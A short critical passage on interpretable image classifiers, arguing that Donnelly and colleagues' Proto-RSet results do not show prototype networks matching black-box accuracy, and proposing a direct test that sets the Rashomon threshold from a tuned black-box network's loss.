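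None of this shows that prototype networks match black boxes, because the limit θ depends on the lowest loss that the chosen backbone and prototypes allow. If a black-box network classified 82% of test photographs correctly and the best prototype network only 79%, the Rashomon set around the prototype network could still be large, with most of its members near 79%. Donnelly and colleagues report no black-box baseline, and they acknowledge that Proto-RSet is not the entire Rashomon set of ProtoPNets. A direct test would set θ from the loss of a well-tuned black-box network and then look for a prototype network with a loss below that limit.
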